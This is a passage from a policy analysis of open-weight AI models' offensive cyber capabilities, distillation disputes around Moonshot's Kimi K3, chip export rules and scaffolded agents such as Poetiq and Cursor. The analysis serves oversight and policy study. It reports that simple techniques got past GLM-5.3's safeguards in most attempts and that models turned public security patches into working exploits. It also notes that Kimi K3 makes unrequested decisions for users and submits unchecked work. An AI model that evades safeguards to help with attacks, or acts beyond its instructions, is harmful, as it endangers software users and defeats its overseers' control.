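| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
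| ExploitGym: tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 has the highest score in the first row, but the three best models are within a point of each other. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by a technology company, also notes that CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a flaw somebody has already found, which is easier than discovering a new one. The other two rows separate the models better. In both, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results but still trailed the best closed models by a wide margin.

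These are the developer's own figures, but outside evidence supports them. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's 24%, although the two used different scaffolds. Japan's AI Safety Institute evaluated GLM-5.3 itself and also found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled, the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. The model was less reliable on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still Irregular's best result for an openly available model.

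*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Z.ai trained the model. The company applied the reinforcement learning recipe from GLM-5.2 to a larger and more varied collection of simulated workspaces in which the model attempted tasks. Z.ai's staff couldn't build enough of these workspaces, so they had AI agents build many. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable before scoring the model's work.

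Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but apparently didn't expect it to become so much better at exploiting them. The company's description of the model's cyber capability as "emergent" is therefore only partly right.

A monitor watching for large pretraining runs would have found no new one between June and August, while the model's exploit scores doubled. Post-training also needs chips, and Z.ai's model card doesn't give the amount. But much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model on tasks, which can look from outside like an ordinary AI service answering customers. A monitor would have learned more by following what Z.ai was training the model to do.

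From 16 June, anyone could download GLM-5.2 and start further training from nearly the same place as Z.ai. Few organisations have Z.ai's chips and experience with reinforcement learning, and building good training tasks is hard, although agents now do part of that work. A company or government that succeeded could keep its model private, and the model would then not appear in any public test. By late 2026, the Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and three published fine-tuned versions. The download count includes repeat downloads and doesn't identify who made them, and the page lists only the versions that people chose to share.

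A test of an open-weight model therefore goes out of date sooner than the base model does. CAISI's July assessment was a fair description of GLM-5.2, but it didn't show how capable the same base model could become with further training. Post-training can probably improve any given base model only so far, but nobody knew in July how close GLM-5.2 was to that limit.

### Two weeks' delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through its own paid service and kept the weights private at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test the model and strengthen its safety and security controls. During this period, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3's cyber abilities in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that once it released the weights, it would lose control over how people modified or used the model.

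Z.ai itself chose when to release GLM-5.3's weights. In its launch post, as quoted by noze, it promised them "in two weeks after launch", or around 28 August. It set that date before the safety testing had finished, and it doesn't appear to have said what test result would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private. The release seems to have gone ahead on schedule, since Epoch AI's researchers describe GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model from August.

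OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a more lasting approach with their models that are best at exploits, by requiring organisations to register before using them. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's launch page.

A month after the weights were due, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the case against open weights, but its finding fits the experience of Epoch AI's researchers. They described their work as a security exercise and used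 GLM-5.3 to attack a web browser, and no company hosting the model refused, including Z.ai, despite whatever it had strengthened in those two weeks.

The delay could still have been useful if defenders had fixed many flaws in the meantime. Z.ai runs a public register of vulnerabilities that its models and outside partners have found. On 18 August, ten days before the weights were due, noze counted 2,436 entries, nearly 1,100 of them rated high or critical. Only 53 were public, and the other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally means the finders are withholding details while the software's maintainers prepare a fix.

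### The lag as preparation time

For hacking, the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe is what UK AISI calls preparation time for defenders. While only closed models have a certain level of hacking ability, their developers can decide who uses it. Defenders with access can search important software for flaws, maintainers can fix them, and users can install the fixes. Any flaw that users have patched before an open-weight model catches up is of little use to attackers.

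Anthropic tried to use the lag in this way. In April it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reports that the two models were close in their ability to write exploits.

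Other estimates are a little longer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's capability index built for cyber skills. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, at a level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study, based on 291 tasks, that put open models about 5.7 months behind. Both estimates fall within UK AISI's range of four to seven months for GLM-5.2. The studies used different tasks and models, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap grew again after July.

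Defenders can't use all of that time. With a six-month lag, for example, they might need one month to get access to the closed model, two to find and confirm flaws, and two more to write and test fixes. Users would then have one month to install them. Confirming flaws can be slow because it often requires skilled people. In one research project that noze describes, an AI search produced 759 crashes in 60 pieces of software, but manual checking found only nine new, exploitable flaws. Hospitals and small companies may take far longer than a month to install an update.

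Nobody can predict when the preparation time will end. A past lag is a guide, but the next open model could come sooner or make a bigger jump, as GLM-5.3 did. Attackers will already have the weights by the time a government has tested the model and published a result.

Open weights help some defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that went wrong, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent many others. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic who thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both are probably right about different defenders. A technology company with its own security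 team can start using a new model immediately, while most organisations depend on someone else to send them an update.

Security updates can help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish the code of a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Anthropic had already shown that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried this with GLM-5.3 and succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer, and cost about $1,000 in computation. The research cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests, so an attacker starting from nothing might have to spend more than $1,000.

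Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after the team spent about another $100,000, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They advise developers to keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days for each successful attack.

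## Moonshot's Kimi K3: a strong model whose making is disputed

On 16 July 2026, a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model ranked just behind the leading American models on several popular tests. British and American government testers measured its hacking skills within a week. How Moonshot built it is much less clear. US officials say the company copied from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used chips that American rules bar Chinese firms from getting, but they have published little evidence for either claim.

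K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of Moonshot's technical report. V4 Pro uses about half as many. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits changes in design and training with a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 (roughly, the same performance for 2.5 times less training compute). Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the work of optimising the low-level code that runs on the company's chips.

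Few people can run K3 themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips, and the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter.

### A lag of one month or five

Moonshot published 35 benchmark results with the launch. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. All three models were less than two months old. These are some of Moonshot's figures:

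| Benchmark | What the model has to do | K3 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (rating) | Office work as an agent | 1,548 | 1,354 | 1,495 | 1,583 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | Tasks from many professions | 1,668 | 1,600 | 1,748 | 1,760 |
| SWE Marathon | Long software projects | 42 | 40 | 39 | 35 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 59 | 73 | 70 |
| APEX-Agents | Long professional tasks | 37.6 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 43.3 |
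| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions, without tools | 43.5 | 49.8 | 44.5 | 53.3 |

The two ratings come from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot ran many of the other tests itself, often using its own scaffold for K3 and a different one for its rivals. The scaffold made little difference on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.3 with an independent one. The choice of tests probably mattered more, since none of the 35 covers hacking, biology or chemistry. Moonshot admits that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that it can make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear.

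Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* explains that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro was less than three months old when K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in Arena's rankings. K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40% less. Moonshot still charged $15 per million output tokens, about four times what DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this pricing with that of R1, the DeepSeek model whose low cost had alarmed investors.

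K3 looks further behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, than on the Artificial Analysis index. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the Epoch index, K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which meant a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong. The Epoch index includes FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which K3 fell behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old.

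Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models earlier in 2026 were on average four to six months behind the frontier, depending on the rule used to measure the lag. K3 was about as far behind as those models. Officials had reason to be surprised by its skill at coding and office work, but less reason to think the whole gap had closed.

### The joint test of hacking skills

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The two institutes tested the model on ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which GLM-5.2 had stalled.

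| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten runs | 0 | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Arbitrary code execution, the most serious result an exploit can have, lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3's 32% came from earlier stages, such as making the program crash in a useful way. Moonshot's own tests, as arxiviq summarises them, show a similar pattern. K3 found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but it failed three-quarters of the tasks that required using an operating system flaw to gain greater control of the machine. It often got partway and couldn't finish, or submitted work it hadn't checked properly.

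K3 was apparently the first open-weight model to complete the network attack. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who runs the model ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. The network had no defenders, as in UK AISI's earlier tests.

The institutes call their results preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. As CAISI had done before, they switched off the American models' outer safeguards. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the network. K3 didn't lead open-weight models for long, since Z.ai reported 54% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3 in August.

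These tests gave two governments a useful measurement of K3's skills before its weights were due, although neither government could have stopped the release. The tests couldn't show how K3 acquired those skills.

### How distillation passes on an agent's skills

Leading developers train agents largely through reinforcement learning. In a common method described by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the developer gives the model hard problems, lets it use tools such as web search or a coding environment, and rewards it for solving them (CNAS 2026). But a weak agent has almost no successes to learn from. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will finish a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 98% per step, it will finish more than a third of the time.

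Distillation can get a model past this early stage. The developer collects records of a stronger agent at work, which show which tool it chose at each step, what it did when a command failed and when it decided it had finished. The developer's own model learns to predict those actions. It can then begin reinforcement learning already succeeding often enough to improve.

A strong model can also grade a weaker model's attempts or write the tasks it practises on. The weaker model may then never train on the stronger model's answers, so comparing the two models' writing might not reveal the connection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the weaker model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain from the stronger model and how much compute the developer has for training. A company that distills another's model therefore still needs chips.

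### Anthropic's account from February

Five months before K3, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described campaigns by three Chinese companies, which together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the campaigns broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

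| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; Claude's grades for other answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use as an agent; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent; tool use |

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. For Moonshot, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

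Only Anthropic has the full logs, and it competes with all three companies and supports export controls on chips. Outsiders have to take much of its account on trust, but the account is more detailed than anything US officials have published about K3. Even if it is entirely accurate, it shows that Moonshot collected Claude's answers but not how much they improved Moonshot's models. Uren (2026) reports that Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba over a campaign from April to June, which Anthropic called the largest it knew of.

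### The accusations about K3

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said the company ran an internal platform to copy from American models on a large scale. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had been used to build K3.

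A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied on X that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The company itself doesn't seem to have responded. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers called the accusations "political" or "reckless". They complained that officials had given no justification, and argued that distillation isn't theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Kratsios had said that ordinary distillation is fair and that he objected to doing it covertly.

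Xian's dates are disputed. scaling01 says Fable 5 launched on 9 June, 37 days before K3, and Axios also dates it to June. Even 37 days is very little time to pretrain, post-train and test a model of K3's size, so Fable 5 could have contributed little or nothing to the base model. It could still have contributed to post-training, since fine-tuning on a few thousand good examples can take days, and Z.ai needed only two months to turn GLM-5.2 into a much stronger model. The dates also don't rule out a contribution from older Claude models, which Moonshot had allegedly been querying before February.

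Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, joined the dispute in September 2026 with a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They name Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and three others, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. In the executive summary, they link DeepSeek's campaigns to two models, R1 and V3, but make only a general charge against Moonshot. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

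The agencies say the six companies extracted "billions of tokens" between them. DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so even 30 billion copied tokens would be less than a thousandth of that model's pretraining data. That many tokens could make a big difference in post-training, but they couldn't replace the work of building a base model.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the record of how they work through a task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the activity started at a low level on 1 July. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the campaign on 28 July. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but gave no technical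 evidence and told CyberScoop it was withholding further details for security reasons. K3 had already launched before most of this activity, which therefore came too late to help train it. If the attribution is right, later models such as K3.1 Pro are more likely to have benefited.

The published weights reveal K3's design but not its training data, so they don't settle the dispute. According to Moonshot's technical report, the company trained specialised versions of K3 for general, agent and coding work, then distilled them into a single model, much as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. A sign of distillation in K3 therefore wouldn't be enough to show that Moonshot distilled Claude.

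Progress over time is also inconclusive. scaling01 found that Chinese models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American models' scores since about autumn 2025. This might reflect distillation, training aimed at well-known tests, or the fact that following is easier than leading. An auditor could learn much more by comparing Anthropic's logs from June and July with Moonshot's training data, but no outsider has access to both.

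### Does K3's weakness at exploits point to distillation?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the government tests contain indirect evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a company copying Claude's answers would get many examples of programming and office work but few exploits. A model trained on those examples could be strong in general but weak at exploits, as K3 is.

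This is possible, but K3's exploit scores are not very strange. K3 scored 32%, far below the best American models' 76% but only six and nine points below the 38% and 41% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. Some of those smaller gaps may be noise, since GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two assessments.

K3's poor result on FrontierMath also counts against the theory, because there is no reason for safety classifiers to block ordinary mathematics. A model that is four or five months behind tends to do badly on the hardest problems in several fields, whether or not its developer copied anything.

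GLM-5.2 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any task either, which fits the theory if Z.ai also distilled American models, as the security agencies allege. But by August Z.ai had more than doubled its exploit scores with GLM-5.3, which it attributes to further reinforcement learning. If American models withhold this kind of help, Z.ai must have got most of the improvement another way. K3 may simply have had too little reinforcement learning of that kind. A fairer test would compare K3's results on subjects that Claude's classifiers block with its results on similarly difficult subjects that they don't.

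### Chips abroad and the November rule

Moonshot was short of computing power when it launched K3. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company paused new subscriptions on 20 July because it couldn't keep up with demand. The shortage is not evidence of where Moonshot trained the model, and Kratsios's claim about Thailand remains unproven.

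Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, repeated this in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Chinese company could still rent Nvidia chips in another company's overseas data centre without importing any. The legal question in the Thai case is therefore whether Moonshot obtained the servers or only paid to use them. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot both acquired and accessed them.

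A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This brings much of the rental business under export control.

Officials learn from a licensing system mainly when somebody applies. Under a separate rule from January 2026, BIS requires applicants to list remote users who are in China or whose parent company has its headquarters there. The company receiving the chips must also screen its customers. If officials get similar information under the November rule, they will know which Chinese developers want access to a data centre, and perhaps how much computing power they would have. They won't know what those developers train, or whether they use Claude's outputs to do it.

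Companies that don't apply don't give officials this information. In the week the US announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The rule seems to have stopped the project before anyone had to describe it in an application. Smuggled chips and chips made in China are also outside the licensing system.

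Moonshot expects the loss of foreign chips to slow it down. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the company rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. Moonshot reportedly expects the usual six months between major releases to double, so Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but that may also slip into 2027.

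If those reports are right, computing power limits Moonshot's progress even if it also distills American models. Anthropic argued in February that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that people who saw Chinese progress as proof that export controls don't work were overlooking how much of that progress came from American models. The expected delays support the point about chips, but they don't show how much distillation contributed to K3.

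Slower releases would also lengthen the lag. If a developer launches a model five months behind the frontier and releases nothing better for six months, the developer will then be eleven months behind. But Moonshot has already followed K3 with K3.1 Pro, and post-training can produce large gains without a new base model, as it did for GLM-5.3.

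## Poetiq and Cursor: advanced agents built on other companies' models

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot pretrain their own models, but a company can build an advanced agent without pretraining one. Poetiq, a small start-up, set a record on a well-known reasoning test in late 2025 with software built around a model rented from Google. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, took an open-weight model from Moonshot, trained it further and sold the result under its own name. Customers learned where the model came from only because an outside developer found a clue in Cursor's data traffic.

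### Poetiq's loop around a rented model

Poetiq set its record on ARC-AGI-2, the abstract-reasoning benchmark that CAISI later used on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training. Two is a low threshold, since up to ten people tried each puzzle, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an average human score of 60%.

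Poetiq's software can control any model its user plugs in. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* lists the steps as generate, critique, refine and verify. On an ARC puzzle they work roughly like this:

1. The model proposes a rule and writes it as a short program.
2. The software runs the program on the example grids and shows the model where the output was wrong.
3. The model uses those errors to write a better program, and the loop repeats.
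4. The software checks the answer before returning it, and stops once the answer passes.

None of this changes the model's weights, so Poetiq can switch to a new model within hours. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Poetiq announced preliminary results with it two days later. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, then confirmed a score of 54% on puzzles it doesn't publish.

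| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest setting (December 2025) | 52.9% | $1.90 |

Poetiq's scaffold added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and made each task nearly 40 times as expensive. Opus 4.5 was the best ordinary commercial model that ARC Prize had verified at the time. Google's own method of improving Gemini 3's results is Deep Think, which lets the model reason for longer. Poetiq beat Deep Think for less than half the price, though Deep Think's price may be unreliable because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks some costs as provisional estimates based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices.

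About three weeks after Poetiq's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which got almost the same score without Poetiq's scaffold at a sixteenth of the cost. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq then ran GPT-5.2 in its scaffold, with some changes to the prompt and code, and scored 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle. That score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 54% because it comes from the public puzzles.

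By spring 2026 single models had passed that too. IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% and a newer Deep Think at 84.6%, while scaffolded systems from two other small companies, Confluence Lab and Imbue, reached 97.9% and 95.1%, apparently on the public puzzles. All four scores are well above Poetiq's original 54%. On this benchmark, a good scaffold seems to have been worth between three weeks and three months of progress in models.

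Outsiders learned about Poetiq's system quickly because the company chose to publish the solver and let ARC Prize test it. If Poetiq had kept the system secret, Google might have noticed unusual requests from one customer, but no government would have had a reason to investigate.

### Gains from outside the model

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from pretraining or standard post-training, and they describe three main kinds. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they cite Poetiq as evidence that a developer can't predict everything its customers will do with a model.

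Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. For example, Google DeepMind built Big Sleep by connecting a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and it was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something the model's developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified list of software flaws. Poetiq's result mixes inference gain and systems gain, since the loop is a system and most of the $30 per task pays for extra computation.

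A company that tests a model before release wants to elicit the most capability that anyone could get out of it. Goemans and colleagues argue that the company can't fully do this. Its testers can try only the scaffolds they know about, and somebody may build a much better one soon after the release. Large computation budgets make each test expensive, and testers usually can't get access to secret assets at all. Stronger base models make the problem worse, because complicated scaffolds, such as those with many cooperating agents, tend to work better with them. A scaffold also spreads more easily than a closed model, since anyone who knows how to build it can copy it.

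Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that testers try to estimate only what somebody with a given budget could achieve in a given time. They also want developers to retest released models when new techniques appear. Researchers can forecast inference gains to some extent, because performance tends to rise predictably with computation. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, and even the present level of asset gains is hard to measure.

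### What repeated attempts can achieve

The simplest inference gain comes from letting the model try again. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent. It fails all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 50% success rate becomes 75% with two attempts and 87.5% with three. A model with a 20% success rate needs eight attempts to get above 80%. If each of those attempts costs less than an eighth as much as one attempt by a stronger model with an 80% success rate, the weaker model is cheaper.

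This arithmetic counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, so in practice someone has to identify the right one. Software tests can often do this for a program, and running an exploit shows whether it works. There is no quick test for whether a legal opinion is good, and a user who receives two conflicting opinions may be no better off than with one.

An imperfect check limits the benefit too. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer but also one in five wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, 100 attempts produce about 10 correct answers and 18 wrong ones that pass. An accepted answer is then right only about 36% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. Poetiq's loop has a similar weakness, since a program can fit all the example grids and still get a new one wrong.

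Real attempts aren't independent either. A model that lacks a skill will keep failing for the same reason. The three invented models below all succeed on half of their first attempts, but they benefit very differently from further ones:

| Chance of success on each task | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 80% on half the tasks, 20% on the rest | 50% | 66% | 95% |
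| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In METR's results, Kimi K2 Thinking failed almost every run of the longest tasks, including some that frontier models could do. Running it twice would have helped with the shorter tasks, where it failed only some of the time. A scaffold that passes on the errors from one attempt to the next, as Poetiq's does, can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

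One objection is that the base model still limits what an agent can do, since Big Sleep and many other impressive scaffolds ran on models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues don't dispute that the model remains important, but they answer that as the abilities available to everyone improve, more people can do something dangerous, even if the most capable systems all depend on frontier models. They want governments and companies to keep overseeing models and to add other kinds of oversight.

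GPT-5.2 caught up with Poetiq on ARC in three weeks, which shows how short a scaffold's advantage can be. But during those weeks, a government relying on Google's own tests of Gemini 3 would have underestimated Poetiq's system.

### Cursor's coding model and its Kimi base

Anysphere has much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it isn't a small business. *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (王, 2026) puts the company's value in March 2026 at around $30 billion and its revenue at about $167 million a month.

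On 19 March, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its Cursor tool. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the company advertised "frontier-level" coding for $2.50 per million output tokens. It reported a score of 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 47.9 for its previous model. In its launch post, Anysphere credited further pretraining and reinforcement learning but didn't name the model it started from.

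Within a day, a developer called Fynn found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515" in a response from Cursor's API. 王 interprets this as referring to Kimi K2.5, reinforcement learning and a training date of 17 March. People at Moonshot then pointed out that Composer 2 had the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as Kimi, and complained that nobody had asked for permission. K2.5's licence requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor earned about eight times that each month but displayed only the name "Composer 2".

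Moonshot soon responded more warmly. In a 20 March post that Willison reproduces, it congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about future models, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Both companies have confirmed that Composer 2 was built on K2.5.

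In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes how Cursor trained the model. Cursor first continued pretraining K2.5 on data that was mostly code. It then applied large-scale reinforcement learning in an environment that closely imitated the real Cursor tool, so the model was trained with the same scaffold it would use once deployed.

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base, which would mean Cursor added roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot had used. Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May with the same base. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of its compute at 85%, or nearly six times the base's compute. If both figures are right, Cursor almost doubled its own training compute in two months. These ratios can matter legally because some rules for companies that modify models depend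 on how much compute they add.

Outsiders can't check these figures, and each company's share of the compute doesn't show how much it contributed to the model's ability. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute on attempts that fail. Cursor also found that better knowledge in the base model led to better results from reinforcement learning, so Moonshot's quarter of the compute may have contributed much more than a quarter of the ability.

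Goemans and colleagues would count fine-tuning for a narrow purpose as a systems gain, but Cursor's training was so extensive that it looks more like model development. A test of K2.5 in January would have poorly predicted what either Composer model could do. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, using a base model that was four months old. The index ranks complete agents, so this result partly reflects Cursor's scaffold.

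*XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026), a brief news item from June, reports that Cursor has started training a model from scratch with chips from Elon Musk's company xAI. If the report is right, a monitor that looks for large pretraining runs could now notice Cursor, but the company had already built one of the best coding agents without such a run.

### Why ancestry is hard to trace

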